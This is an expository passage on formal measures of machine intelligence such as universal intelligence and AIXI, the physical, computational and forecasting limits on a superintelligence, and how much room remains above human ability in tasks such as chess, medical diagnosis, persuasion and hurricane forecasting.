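One of the agents that *Universal Intelligence* ranks learns much as Thorndike's cats did. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the best record. It ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. But it fails when the reward comes from alternating between two actions, because its table doesn't include what it did last. It also fails at a playground slide, where resting at the bottom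 brings a small reward and climbing brings none. Climbing and then sliding down would earn more than five times as much as resting for two turns, but the agent considers only the next reward.

A longer record of past events solves the first problem, and planning one more step ahead solves the second. An association learner can therefore score much higher without changing how it gathers statistics. Whether this counts as more association or as something new depends on how broadly one defines "association", as it does with human memory for sequences.

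The weights are the most questionable part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a game in which a player receives $10 for every "yes" but is shot for saying it in the thirteenth round, so following the simplest theory is fatal. They still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because nothing in the first twelve rounds suggested any danger.

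K also depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently strange language can make any particular string look simple. Switching between two reasonable languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even this could change which of two agents ranks higher. The measure is therefore one defensible way of weighting tasks, and it doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there are others.

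AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no algorithm can converge on its exact choices, even with unlimited time, but one can converge on an agent whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as desired. However, according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly increasing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. The theory gives no reason for machines to stop at the human level, but it doesn't provide a practical way to get far beyond it.

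### Physics, experiments and computation

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to a superintelligence however it learned. Some come from physics: no signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits are far above human abilities. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in the 1/200 of a second between two firings of a fast brain cell. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase more than 10²⁹ bits a second.

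The time experiments take is a more serious constraint. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is. But a more intelligent designer could choose better trials, run more of them at once and learn more from each.

Computational complexity limits what extra computing power can achieve. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle with n switches is to try all 2ⁿ settings, and a computer can try 10¹⁸ a second. It needs about a second for 60 switches, 20 minutes for 70 and 40,000 years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time, so a better method, if one existed, would help far more.

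Such limits usually describe the worst case, and approximate solutions are often good enough. Some supposed limits may also be wrong. Computer scientists have long relied on the exponential time hypothesis, roughly the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026.

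Logic imposes limits that no computer can overcome. One is the halting problem. Another, proved by Kurt Gödel, is that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. As far as anyone knows, these limits apply to people too, and they leave plenty of mathematics to discover. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do specific things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

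### Forecasts of chaotic systems

Incomplete observation is a particular problem for weather forecasters, who can measure the atmosphere in only a limited number of places and with limited precision. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small initial errors grow, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend. Sotala notes that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

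Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when they reach 32 times today's measurement error. The forecast is then useful for ten days, because 2⁵ = 32. Halving the measurement error extends this to twelve days. To reach twenty days, forecasters would have to make the measurement error 32 times smaller. Even a perfect reasoner would face this limit, because many different states of the atmosphere fit the same measurements and lead to different weather.

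But forecasts also go wrong because the model is flawed or there isn't enough time to run it, and a better learner could reduce both problems. Sotala adds that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are close to it.

### Room above human ability

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, which two players can fill in at most 362,880 orders, and a careful player can always get at least a draw. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that player. It also could not be better than anyone else at guessing the tosses of a fair coin.

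Chess left the best human players a lot of room to improve. With about 30 possible moves at each turn, there are roughly 10¹¹⁸ ways to play a game of 40 moves a side. Nobody can examine them all, so better judgement and deeper search keep improving play. Before computers overtook the best human players, it would have been hard to tell how far those players were from the limit.

Some of the largest measured margins over people are in medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Microsoft AI's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Specialists might have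 done better than generalists on hard cases in their own fields. The comparison is therefore a much weaker test than Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is outperforming large groups of experts. On the hard cases, a better system could improve accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, although it might also need fewer tests.

Persuasion has no such fixed maximum. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. How much further persuasion could go depends on the listeners, who have limited money and may refuse to give any.

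The gain in hurricane forecasting is smaller, as one might expect in a chaotic system, and it is over earlier models rather than people. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors doubled every two days, as in the example above, gaining a day would be equivalent to starting with a 29% smaller error. Each further day would require cutting the remaining starting error by another 29%, and once the model was nearly perfect, only better measurements could do that.
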